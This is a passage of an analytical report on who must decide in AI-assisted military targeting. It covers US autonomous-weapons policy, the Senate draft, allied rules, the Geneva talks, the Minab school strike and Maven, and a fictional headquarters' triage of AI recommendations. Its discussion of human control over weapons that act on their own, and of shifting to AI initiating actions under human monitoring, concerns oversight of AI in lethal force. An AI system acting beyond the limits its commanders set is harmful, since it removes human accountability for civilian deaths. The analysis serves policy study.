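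That wording applies the duty to design, so a weapon that would allow an operator to exercise judgment complies even if the operator exercises none on a particular occasion. A separate paragraph requires people who authorize or operate the weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war and the rules of engagement. The word "appropriate" also sets no fixed amount of judgment. In a 2018 working paper for talks in Geneva, the U.S. government explained that it had chosen a flexible term because the right level of judgment differs across weapons, kinds of warfare, situations and even functions of a single weapon.

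The directive sets more specific limits on the weapon, which must complete its engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator. These limits allow a commander's advance judgment to control a machine that acts later, since that judgment holds only for the place and period the commander had in mind.

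New autonomous weapons also need senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the system. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. An approved weapon must repeat the process if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

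Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review, as are non-lethal systems, such as jammers, used against equipment. Supervised autonomous defenses are also exempt if they protect bases, crewed ships and vehicles, or drones from sudden or massed attack and engage only materiel targets such as incoming missiles. The department can also waive requirements. ETO Agora, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists a provision that would require the secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days, including the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

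The senior officials who conduct these reviews approve a type of weapon, perhaps years before anyone fires it, and never see the individual targets. The directive therefore reserves a procurement decision for them and leaves the decision to strike to "commanders and operators", whose rank it does not specify.

### The gap where decision support sits

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems "that are not weapon systems." A program that finds targets and ranks them for an officer, as the Maven Smart System does, therefore appears to fall outside it. The program's output may go to a weapon that the directive does cover, but this adds little oversight, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the targets, even when the machine finds, cues and prioritizes them.

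An officer's approval therefore has the legal effect of keeping the whole arrangement classified as semi-autonomous. The classification is the same whether the officer reads each file and chooses or approves 80 files an hour on trust, although in the second case the machine has in effect chosen the targets.

Critics of the directive disagree about how to change it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system, including the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, wants a more modest update, arguing that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapon" means. The CSIS proposal would extend the directive to the systems that matter most to a targeting staff. But a kill chain also contains databases, maps and chat programs, and a rule that sent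 each software update to three senior officials would create the same queue at the Pentagon that the fictional commander has at the headquarters. A workable version would have to single out the functions that nominate or rank targets.

Softer rules do cover decision support. The AI ethical principles the department adopted in 2020 require personnel to exercise appropriate judgment and care and to remain responsible for their use of AI. A 2021 memo set out six tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on how well the department follows those tenets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the GAO surveyed officials from ten projects, some of them tools for identifying targets or improving tactical decisions. Most had taken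 at least initial steps to follow the tenets. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse. The division that teaches the guidelines was authorized to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, "not a department instruction."

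Current practice is a weak safeguard too, because doctrine can change it. In April 2026 the Joint Staff approved a revised targeting publication that it has not released. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carried the report. The publication says a human initiates actions in today's systems and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It also says the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

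Both accounts can be true, since the Pentagon was describing present systems and the new chapter concerns future ones. But a headquarters can't treat the Pentagon's assurance as a permanent rule, and the assurance doesn't specify which operational decisions count as critical.

### NSPM-11 and the missing update

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on June 5, 2026, ordered the secretary of defense (whom it calls the secretary of war) to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline or what an update changed, so a staff should confirm which version is in force before relying on the 2023 wording. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported before the deadline that the order had raised concern because it coincided with a push to use AI in large operations such as those in Venezuela and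 Iran.

The memorandum requires the update to promote the "deliberate adoption" of AI that stays within the chain of command and leaves existing operational authorities intact. AI systems must be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person on the loop, who watches and can intervene, could satisfy that definition, which does not require anyone to approve an action beforehand.

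NSPM-11 provides that commanders, directors and agency heads "shall remain responsible and accountable" for meeting "these obligations" at every level of command. The obligations are those listed just before that sentence, against censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance and in favor of Americans' civil liberties and privacy. Out of context, the sentence can look like a rule about strikes, but commanders answer for strikes under the law of war, military law and their own chain of command.

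### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

The draft defense authorization act for fiscal 2027, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10, would turn much of this policy into statute. It would require the department to ensure appropriate levels of human judgment and to design and use the systems so that commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had pressed for a similar provision (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

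The draft's main improvement on the directive is that it gives the word "appropriate" some content. Systems would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them and to intervene or terminate an action
- include fail-safes that permit manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The last item would probably help a headquarters most, because without a record of why the software put a truck at the top of the list, nobody can later tell whether the officer who approved it had reason to object. But none of the four items requires a person to approve a strike before it happens. The draft would also write the senior review into law and set up a repository for failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

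The committee's text would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not cover nuclear targeting, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

These safeguards are part of a bill that broadly favors the technology, and the committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of it. The Pentagon's testing office would have to confirm that the weapons work as expected against a thinking enemy, in a year when the department's budget request cut that office's funds by two-thirds. The committee approved the bill in June, which is the last confirmed stage. The provisions will have no legal force unless the House and Senate agree on a common text and it becomes law.

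### British and Australian wording

In its 2022 policy paper on defense AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the British Ministry of Defence called it unacceptable for weapons to identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement." This phrase is as flexible as the American one, because context determines how much involvement is enough. It emphasizes whether people are involved, while the American directive emphasizes whether the design lets them exercise judgment. Involvement is arguably the weaker standard, because a person can be involved in a strike without judging anything. A firmer British rule, the ministry's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, applies to AI across the armed forces and not only to weapons, so a British staff has fewer grounds for treating decision support as exempt.

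In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described a "system of control" rather than a single test. The system begins with law and weapon design and continues through testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the targeting process to evaluation after use. The officer who approves a strike is one control among many. This approach is realistic about how armed forces work, and it discourages the idea that one person's approval is enough to make a strike acceptable. Its weakness is that people at each layer can assume that those at another will catch a fault. Adding layers also does not help if people at several of them trust the same outdated record, as apparently happened before the strike on the school in Minab.

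A coalition headquarters would have to reconcile these formulations. This is easier than it sounds because all three governments accept some version of the same law on attacks. In practice, their policies differ in which systems they cover and what officers must record.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties make decisions by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and in October 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee to call for negotiations on an instrument.

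The convention's review conference ended in the early hours of November 21 without agreeing on binding rules. A group of governmental experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the parties settled on the word "develop" because some delegations refused "negotiate," and it names both the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, attributes the block on formal negotiations to Russia.

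Headlines variously described the result as progress and collapse. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" and noted that the path to a binding treaty remained open. The Stop Killer Robots coalition called the mandate "watered-down." The result has no immediate effect on a headquarters. No new international rule will arrive before 2028, and a single objector can still block one then.

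Even a treaty might not change targeting staffs' work much. By 2025 the experts' draft text used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control," which is close to British policy. It also defined the weapons it covered as systems that identify or select targets and engage them without human intervention. A system whose recommendations need an officer's approval would probably not meet that definition.

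### What the fictional headquarters may not hand over

The staff lawyer can reduce all this to a short list.

| Source | Who must decide | What it reserves | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Whoever plans or decides on the attack, at any rank | Verifying the target, choosing the means, weighing civilian harm | Binding, by treaty or custom |
| U.S. nuclear policy | The president | Use of nuclear weapons | Policy with a statutory statement behind it; presidents have delegated it |
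| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Senior Pentagon officials | Development and fielding of new autonomous weapons | Binding inside the department, which can revise or waive it |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 text) | Commanders and operators | An "appropriate" level of judgment over force | Binding inside the department, but flexible |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027 | Commanders and operators | "Ultimate human responsibility" over force | None unless enacted |
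| British policy | People at a level that suits the context | Involvement when a weapon selects and attacks | Binding as national policy |
| Geneva talks | Not settled | Not settled | None |

Of the 600 daily recommendations, 320 are image labels and 140 are sensor moves, and no rule specifies who must decide on these. The duty to verify still indirectly covers some of them, because a wrong label can mislead the person who decides on an attack. The 90 additions to the target list and the 50 strikes need people who can carry out the duties in Article 57, but the commander does not have to be one of them.

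Orders from higher up determine which decisions need the commander. Suppose the rules of engagement keep four of the 50 daily strikes with this commander and send two to a higher headquarters (both numbers are invented). At ten minutes each, the four take 40 minutes of the commander's six hours. If the commander makes 24 decisions a day, someone in the commander's own headquarters added the other 20.

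### One judgment per attack, or a standard that varies

Governments and campaigners in Geneva disagree about how close human judgment must be to the use of force. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants binding rules that prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. It would limit the duration, area and scale of use of all others so that people can exercise judgment and control over a specific attack. Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch likewise demand "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The United States prefers its flexible standard and opposes a treaty that would fix how much human judgment is required.

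The ICRC's best argument comes from Article 57. The duties to verify, to weigh and to cancel concern facts that change. A commander who releases a weapon on Monday to look for launchers until Thursday can't know then that one of them will stop beside a school. If no person looks again, nobody has weighed the harm to children there against the value of that launcher, because the person accountable for the strike has judged such strikes only in general.

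American officials can reply that the commander should not release the weapon on those terms. The directive already requires limits of time and area that match the commander's intentions, and a short search over open desert leaves the commander little to reconsider. Some defenses also work only if no one has to judge each interception. A ship facing 20 incoming missiles would sink if it had to wait for those judgments, and the delay would protect no civilian. The two sides are closer on missile defense than their slogans suggest, because the ICRC's proposal restricts weapons that attack objects instead of banning them, which leaves room for such defenses.

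The American side also argues that a human decision about a specific target may be worse than a machine's. In 1988 the crew of the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending toward them. Officers had judged that specific attack minutes before it happened, and they were wrong. On this view, governments that aim to spare civilians should require whatever mix of people and machines makes the fewest mistakes.

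The case shows that human judgment does not guarantee a good decision under extreme time pressure. But a machine left alone would not necessarily have done better, because showing a climb is easier than deciding what the climb means. Error rates also come from tests, while an enemy tries to create conditions that nobody tested. And better performance does not settle who is accountable when the system kills the wrong people.

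The flexible standard's main weakness is that it sets no minimum level of human judgment. The department that wants the weapon also decides what level is "appropriate" for it, and the standard does not prevent that level from falling as the pace of war rises. Under the April targeting doctrine, humans are expected to move from initiation to monitoring, which shows how the level could fall without any change to the standard's wording. The senior review that American defenders of flexibility can cite as a check is done by the same department, and many systems do not go through it.

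It seems right for the standard to vary with the setting, since it has to cover a range of weapons, but the critics also seem right that it needs a minimum. For strikes on land near civilians, a reasonable minimum is that one qualified person examines each case, because the relevant facts differ from target to target and there is usually time to check them. The ICRC's position would not require that person to be senior, and the American position would allow this rule.

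The dispute is less useful for decision support, because an officer's approval of a Maven recommendation formally satisfies both camps' tests even if it is careless.

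## Separating judgment from routine work inside a decision

In the fictional headquarters, the rules of engagement account for only four of the commander's 24 daily decisions, so the staff need a defensible way to pick the other 20. They do better to ask the same five questions about every recommendation than to send the commander every strike, because many strikes are easy to decide and sending them all would overload the commander.

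### Five questions

1. Can someone still undo the decision before it does harm?
2. Does it trade values against each other in a way that no standing order settles?
3. Could it have political or escalatory effects?
4. Is the case unlike earlier ones?
5. Do many small decisions of this kind add up to a large one?

The test's five questions come from different sources, and some have better support than others. The first question is ordinary prudence, and no research on targeting supports it. The questions about values and politics follow Summers's argument in War on the Rocks, a magazine on defense and strategy. The questions about values and unfamiliar cases also draw on Goldfarb and Lindsay's two conditions, difficult judgment and sparse data. The fifth question draws on accounts of the Minab school strike. Nobody has tested whether officers who use all five questions sort cases better than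 officers who rely on experience.

A decision should go to the commander if nobody can undo it and the answer to question 2, 3 or 4 is yes. Counting the worrying answers would not work, because the first question tests how serious a mistake would be, while the other three test whether existing guidance covers the case. If irreversibility alone were enough, all 50 strikes would go back to the commander, since nobody can undo a strike. A strike on a launcher in empty desert is final but raises no other difficulty, so a subordinate can approve it under instructions. Dividing drone hours between two brigades favors one over the other, but the duty officer can usually reverse the split the next day.

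The fifth question applies to a stream of cases, so the commander sets the total or the rule and leaves individual cases to others.

Staffs may answer the first question too generously. Adding a target to a list is final in practice if nobody is due to look at the entry again before the aircraft take off, even though staffs can in principle delete it at any time.

### What the staff can prepare

The staff can still do most of the work in a reserved decision. Deciding whether to strike the truck beside the school involves gathering data, identifying the truck, estimating the damage, choosing a weapon, weighing harm against gain, and timing the strike. The commander has to weigh harm against gain. The staff can prepare the other five parts, though each also requires some judgment.

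Whoever gathers the data has to decide when to stop looking, because the launcher may leave during another hour of watching. NATO's standard of "reasonable certainty" about the truck's identity doesn't specify a percentage, and it makes sense to demand more certainty beside a school than in a desert. The damage estimate depends heavily on whether the targeteers assume the school is in session, so the file should state that assumption next to the number.

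The choice of weapon shows fairly exactly where the specialists' preparation ends. Suppose they compare three weapons (all figures are invented). A large bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying the launcher and would injure four civilians on average. A small bomb has a 70 percent chance and would injure one. An older missile has a 60 percent chance and would injure three. The specialists can rule out the missile without asking anyone, because the small bomb is better on both counts. But the commander must decide whether the large bomb's additional 20 percentage points of success justify injuring three more civilians on average.

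Another option is to strike later. If the school empties at three o'clock, a strike after that would injure almost nobody, but suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the truck will have gone. The large bomb would then succeed 0.6 × 0.9, or 54 percent, of the time. The small bomb would succeed only 42 percent of the time without meaningfully reducing injuries, so the staff can rule out using it later.

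| Option (all figures invented) | Chance of destroying the launcher | Expected civilian injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 90% | 4 |
| Small bomb now | 70% | 1 |
| Large bomb after three o'clock | 54% | Almost none |

A commander can compare these options in a few minutes. The averages leave out a lot, including how uncertain they are and whether the injured would be children, so the commander should be able to ask for the underlying file.

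Preparation can also go too far. Summers warns in War on the Rocks of a "triage trap," in which AI-assisted work settles which options a commander sees. If the software ranks options by speed and the staff pass on only the top two, the commander never hears about the option of waiting until three o'clock. A short list of the options the staff removed, with the reason for each, would guard against this with little extra work.

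### A lawful strike that would end ceasefire talks

Summers describes a case in which the staff can do all their work properly and still leave the hardest part undone. Intelligence finds a senior enemy commander, responsible for scores of coalition deaths, in a compound in a crowded area. The identification is positive and the damage estimate falls within the proportionality limits, so the strike is lawful. But the compound is near a site of great cultural significance. The commander is also talking to a faction that is exploring a ceasefire through a back channel that took months to set up.

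A strike would almost certainly end those talks. It would also produce images that allied governments would struggle to defend when public support at home is already weakening. The man then prepares to move, and nobody knows where he is going.

According to War on the Rocks, British targeting doctrine assigns the two questions in this case to separate advisers. The legal adviser considers whether a strike would comply with international law, and the policy adviser considers whether the force should strike. Both advisers can do much of the preparation. A diplomat can estimate how likely the talks are to succeed without this man, and analysts can estimate the chance of finding him again. The decision-maker still has to choose between losing him and losing the talks, and answer for that choice.

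Summers says no algorithm resolves this. A program could calculate an answer, but whoever told it how much weight to give the man's death would be making the decision. Summers expects that the guardrails could move, unevenly, as AI gets better at weighing competing considerations.

The example also raises a problem for the sorting test, because back channels are secret and the staff officer who asks about political effects may not know that this one exists. The commander may not know either, or may not have the authority to decide what a ceasefire is worth to the government. A headquarters therefore needs at least one person with access to such information who can put a strike on hold without telling everyone in the room why. If the case reaches the commander, the right decision may be to refer it to a higher authority.

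### Judging a class of cases in advance

Some decisions involve hard judgment but leave no time for it. Automated air defenses can complete an engagement without human intervention, but only under narrow conditions that a person has set beforehand. For example, a commander might allow a battery to fire by itself for the next six hours at anything that approaches the base from the north above a certain speed without a friendly identification signal. By doing this, the commander judges in advance every object that fits the description.

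Setting the limits in advance lets the commander consult a lawyer and a weapons specialist instead of deciding in the seconds before impact. The limits also apply the same way to similar cases, which tired officers often judge differently. But the commander gives up the chance to notice a feature of the individual case that the limits left out.

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both of its crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile because it met criteria that people had set long before, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found that the criteria were too broad for the threat Iraq posed, and that the jet's identification signal had probably failed.

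Conditions can also change while every case still fits the limits. Take the order that lets subordinates strike any launcher in an empty stretch of desert, and suppose that one strike in 200 would kill a herder (the figures are invented). Over 40 strikes, the expected number of deaths is 0.2. If a drought then drives the herds to wells inside the zone and the risk rises to one in 20, the expected number rises to two. Each officer has followed the order, and no single file looks very different from last month's, so the change may go unnoticed until someone adds up the deaths.

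The commander was judging a desert with few people in it, but the order probably recorded only the map coordinates. If an order also states the assumption ("few herders use this area before June"), subordinates can compare it with what they see. The order should also expire, like the six-hour order for the air defense battery, so that whoever made the judgment has to check the conditions again.

### Command choices in supply and air tasking

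CSET's 2026 study of decision support beyond targeting examines two processes that look mostly routine: the resupply of ammunition to the Army's artillery and rocket units, and the joint air tasking cycle, which produces each day's flying orders. CSET expects software to make both faster and more flexible, with fewer people and no loss of quality or human judgment. The expected gains, which CSET compares to those the 18th Airborne Corps achieved in targeting, are projections from case studies, not measured results.

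Most resupply work is counting and scheduling. Units report what they have fired, and planners calculate what is left, find trucks and choose roads. A commander adds little to this while there is enough ammunition for everyone.

Dividing supplies during a shortage requires judgment. Suppose two rocket battalions each ask for 200 rockets, the depot has 300, and neither battalion can finish its mission with fewer than 180 (all figures invented). An even split gives each 150, and both fail. Giving one battalion 200 and the other 100 lets the first succeed. The total shortfall is 100 rockets either way, so a program that minimizes only the total shortfall would rate the two plans equally. Choosing which battalion goes short is a command decision because it determines where the force will accept risk. Nobody can reverse that choice once the trucks have left and the fighting has started.

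Air tasking is similar. Software can match aircraft to targets, schedule tankers and find conflicts between flights. The joint force commander still has to decide how much of the air effort should go to defending the fleet, supporting troops or hitting targets deep in enemy territory. CSET sees a chance to reconsider the decades-old 72-hour timeline for planning daily sorties. A shorter cycle could be more efficient, but it would also give analysts and lawyers less time to find mistakes, so a commander who shortens it should decide which checks to keep.

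The main obstacle CSET found was access to data. Much of the data the software would need exists only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that each unit designed itself. If a resupply program relies on last week's spreadsheet, it will send trucks to the wrong battery.

### How routine work failed at Minab

Accounts of the Minab school strike describe the same problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that at least 123 of the dead were children and gives the fullest account of how an outdated record survived.

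Commercial satellite images suggest that walls and entrances separated the school from the Revolutionary Guard base by 2017. A 2018 image shows bright walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the newspaper that some American analysts had noticed the changes. One reportedly logged them in 2019, in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, an Indian retelling of the reporting on the investigation, adds that people reviewed the building in later years without updating that database. The site was still classified as a Guard facility when it entered Maven with other potential targets, and it became a recommended target for the first day.

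Updating a building's record would easily pass the first four questions. An analyst can correct an entry tomorrow, the work involves no conflict of values or politics, and there are thousands of similar records. A staff would rightly conclude that no commander needs to do it. But a strike later depended on the entry, which nobody had corrected. Officials described the disaster to the Los Angeles Times as an accumulation of smaller decisions rather than a single catastrophic one.

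More command judgment at the weighing stage probably would not have helped. A commander who knew the building was a school would have had nothing to weigh, and one who relied on the file would have believed it was a Revolutionary Guard naval facility. The test identifies which decisions need a commander, but the others may still need checking. A headquarters that assumes they are safe to leave unchecked will neglect its records.

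Some of the more important choices were command decisions, even if they looked like scheduling or staffing. The administration demanded an overwhelming assault, which shortened the time for finalizing targets. Officials told the newspaper that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already dismantled most of the units that worked to reduce civilian harm, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because leaders had decided to leave it out of planning. Such reviews were customary but not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site.

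### What investigators have found about Minab

The United States has published no findings on the Iran school strike. The Pentagon began its full investigation in March, and officials say it has been nearly complete for months. In mid-October 2026, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until after the midterms at the earliest. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was continuing. By early December, news organizations had reported no release. The House committee's draft defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion.

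The main published findings come from the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on September 17 that it had reasonable grounds to believe the United States had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission thought the failure to update intelligence and confirm the target went beyond negligence to recklessness. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission also concluded the missiles hit the building they were aimed at. The mission's report is not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected it.

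The two investigations seem to differ on an important point. The UN mission reported that the United States relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, while the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times described an old classification that nobody had corrected. Both accounts may be true, but they call for different remedies, because checking a record's age would not expose a false report about who was inside that morning.

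Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. If the reports are accurate, the 2019 note strengthens that argument, because the military already had the information it needed.

### Maven's role at Minab

Officials say that the bombed school's site had a record in Maven and that staff used the AI software to prepare the target list, but there is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school independently. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026), an opinion article in Stanford's student newspaper, relays a Washington Post report that Maven suggested and prioritized targets in the campaign. But a former senior defense official had cautioned the Post against assuming that Maven nominated this site, because it had probably been on American target lists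 for years. Maven may still have moved the site up the list, though it is not publicly known how the site came to be recommended for the first day.

The allegation of over-reliance has more support, though it comes from unnamed officials, who told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company later added functions to re-examine the intelligence behind a target. If so, staff may have been relying on Maven for a check it did not yet perform.

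NDTV's *"Will Find You"* (2026) quotes a former CIA director who believed a human made the decision with help from AI, and presents this as a rebuttal of the over-reliance claim. This is only his opinion, and even if he is right, it does not rebut the claim, because a human can make the decision and still trust the software too much.

At Minab, the staff may have thought the software was checking for old data, while the company thought this was the staff's job. Before a headquarters classifies a task as routine, it should be able to name the person who would notice a mistake in it.

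### Ten decisions sorted

The examples below apply the test to hypothetical cases. "In advance" means that the commander sets a limit and others apply it.

| Decision | What settles it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the label "truck" on an object in an image | An analyst can still correct it before a strike | Analyst |
| Send the scheduled ammunition to a battery when stocks are full | Reversible, familiar | Supply officer |
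| Strike a launcher in empty desert | Final, but within limits the commander has set | Subordinate |
| Strike a launcher beside an occupied school | Final, and trades values | Commander |
| Strike an enemy leader who is in ceasefire talks | Final, with political effects | Commander, or a higher authority |
| Give one brigade the last rockets and leave another short | Final once fighting starts, and trades values | Commander |
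| Fly a drone close to a neutral country's border | A crossing is final and has political effects | Commander, in advance |
| Fire at a missile approaching the base | Final, with no time to ask | Commander, in advance |
| Keep the record of a building's use | Reversible, but many strikes depend on such records | Analyst, under an age limit the commander sets |
| Raise the daily number of strikes from 300 to 500 | Many small decisions add up | Commander |

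Reasonable officers could dispute several rows. The answers also depend on the situation. On the first day of a truce, the desert strike would move up to the commander because it would then have political effects. The staff therefore cannot fill in such a table once and keep it for the whole war.

### From 600 recommendations to 24

The staff of the fictional headquarters apply the test to a day's work, again with invented numbers, starting with the 50 strikes. Two go to a higher headquarters and four to the commander under the rules of engagement, which leaves 44. All 44 are irreversible. Seven involve a trade between values that no standing order settles, another three could have political effects, and two more are unlike anything the staff have handled. Those 12 go to the commander, and the remaining 32 stay with others.

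The staff treat the 90 additions to the target list as final because the list becomes an order overnight and nobody is assigned to reopen individual entries. The commander decides on eight of them because three require trading one value against another, four could have political effects, and one is unfamiliar.

Five of the 140 sensor moves would take a drone near a neutral border. Under the test, these moves should go to the commander, but sensor moves have a ten-minute deadline, which a busy commander would often miss. The commander instead draws a line on the map that no drone may cross, and the duty officer applies it. The commander doesn't need to review any of the 320 image labels individually, but does set the minimum confidence level that every label must meet before the software shows it to an analyst.

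| Recommendation (all figures invented) | Per day | To higher headquarters | To commander under rules of engagement | To commander under the test | To others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image labels | 320 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 320 |
| Sensor moves | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| Additions to the target list | 90 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 82 |
| Strikes on new targets | 50 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 32 |
| All | 600 | 2 | 4 | 20 | 574 |

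The commander's 24 decisions are therefore 16 strikes and eight additions. The additions can wait until the end of the day. If the commander always opens a waiting strike before a waiting addition, the earlier queueing model gives a mean wait of 12 minutes for strikes and 36 for additions, compared with 20 for both when they are opened in order of arrival. The share of strikes that wait more than 20 minutes falls from 34 percent to 22 percent, but the commander would still open three or four strikes a day too late.

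The total of 24 depends on the cases and the standing orders, so it can change quickly. If the enemy began parking launchers beside schools, the test might pick out 25 strikes a day instead of 12. With the other 12 decisions, the commander would face 37, which at ten minutes each would take 370 minutes, ten more than the commander has. A staff under that pressure may start to answer "no" to the second question because the commander is busy. They should still answer honestly and ask the commander either to set limits for more classes of case or to let another qualified officer judge some of the cases.

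## Delegating authority while keeping commanders accountable

In the fictional headquarters, people other than the commander handle 574 of the day's 600 recommendations, including 32 for strikes, but the commander still answers for all of them. Armed forces faced this problem long before they had software, and they mostly deal with it by deciding beforehand what a subordinate may do and how the commander will learn what happened.

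### Mission command and the commander's intent

Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over others' work and ends up with more than he can finish. He preferred to state the objective, issue few orders and leave the tactics to the officers on the spot. Western armies now call this mission command. The U.S. Army's doctrine on command, *ADP 6-0* (2019), justifies the approach partly on the grounds that no single person can keep up with the number of decisions combat requires.

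Mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, its key tasks and the situation the commander wants at the end. Commanders write it themselves, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. The intent lets a subordinate act sensibly when an order no longer fits the facts. Suppose the general's intent is to stop missile launches against a port until a supply convoy docks on Thursday, without turning the local herders against the force. A colonel who finds a launcher on Friday can work out that destroying it matters less once the convoy has docked, although no rule forbids the strike.

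Under the doctrine, commanders should tighten or loosen control according to factors such as the risk, their subordinates' training, mutual trust, and legal and ethical ambiguity. They must also identify the decisions they will not delegate. Where they can, they should reduce risk themselves, for example by giving subordinates fewer tasks or more time, so that subordinates do not have to make unnecessary decisions about risk.

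Practice often falls short of this. In the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Stephen Townsend, then head of the Army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere." *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* gives one reason, which is that some writers reduce mission command to centralized planning with decentralized execution, even though Russia's rigid system also leaves execution to subordinates. Officers who may only approve the software's top-ranked option are in a similar position, because they carry out a decision they had little part in making.

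### Rules of engagement and approval ranks

The commander's intent explains the purpose of an operation, and rules of engagement limit how units pursue it by specifying which forces count as hostile, which weapons a unit may use and where, and whose approval it needs. American rules also preserve every unit's right to defend itself against a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one, and commanders can extend that protection to partner forces. A unit under fire may have only seconds to respond, so self-defense strikes need fewer approvals than planned ones.

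For other strikes, the rank of the person who holds target engagement authority depends largely on the expected harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) describes an older version of the American method for estimating that harm. Defense Daily reports that commands now use a later, classified version.

The 2009 method has five levels. Staff first confirm that the target is valid and check whether anything protected is nearby. They then estimate the damage from a general class of weapon, then from a particular weapon, and then from that weapon with its fuze or angle of attack adjusted to reduce harm. They stop once a level shows a low risk. If the risk is still high after four levels, they estimate casualties from the number of people likely to be in the area at that time of day.

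Decisions go to a higher rank when the estimate of civilian harm is higher. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as The Cipher Brief quotes it, describes procedures for presenting targets with greater risks of incidental harm to more senior commanders. Joint Staff training slides list a separate process for sensitive targets, which can go as high as the secretary of defense or the president. In the fictional headquarters, using invented limits, a colonel might approve strikes with no expected civilian casualties, and the commander might approve strikes with up to five. Anything above that would go to the next headquarters.

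American forces long used such a limit, called the noncombatant casualty cut-off value. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had to approve any planned strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. The New York Times reported that commanders proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he approved them all. A cut-off ensures that someone senior sees the case, but that person may be no more cautious than the officers below. It can also tempt staff to lower an estimate from 31 to 29, or to treat any strike below the limit as acceptable.

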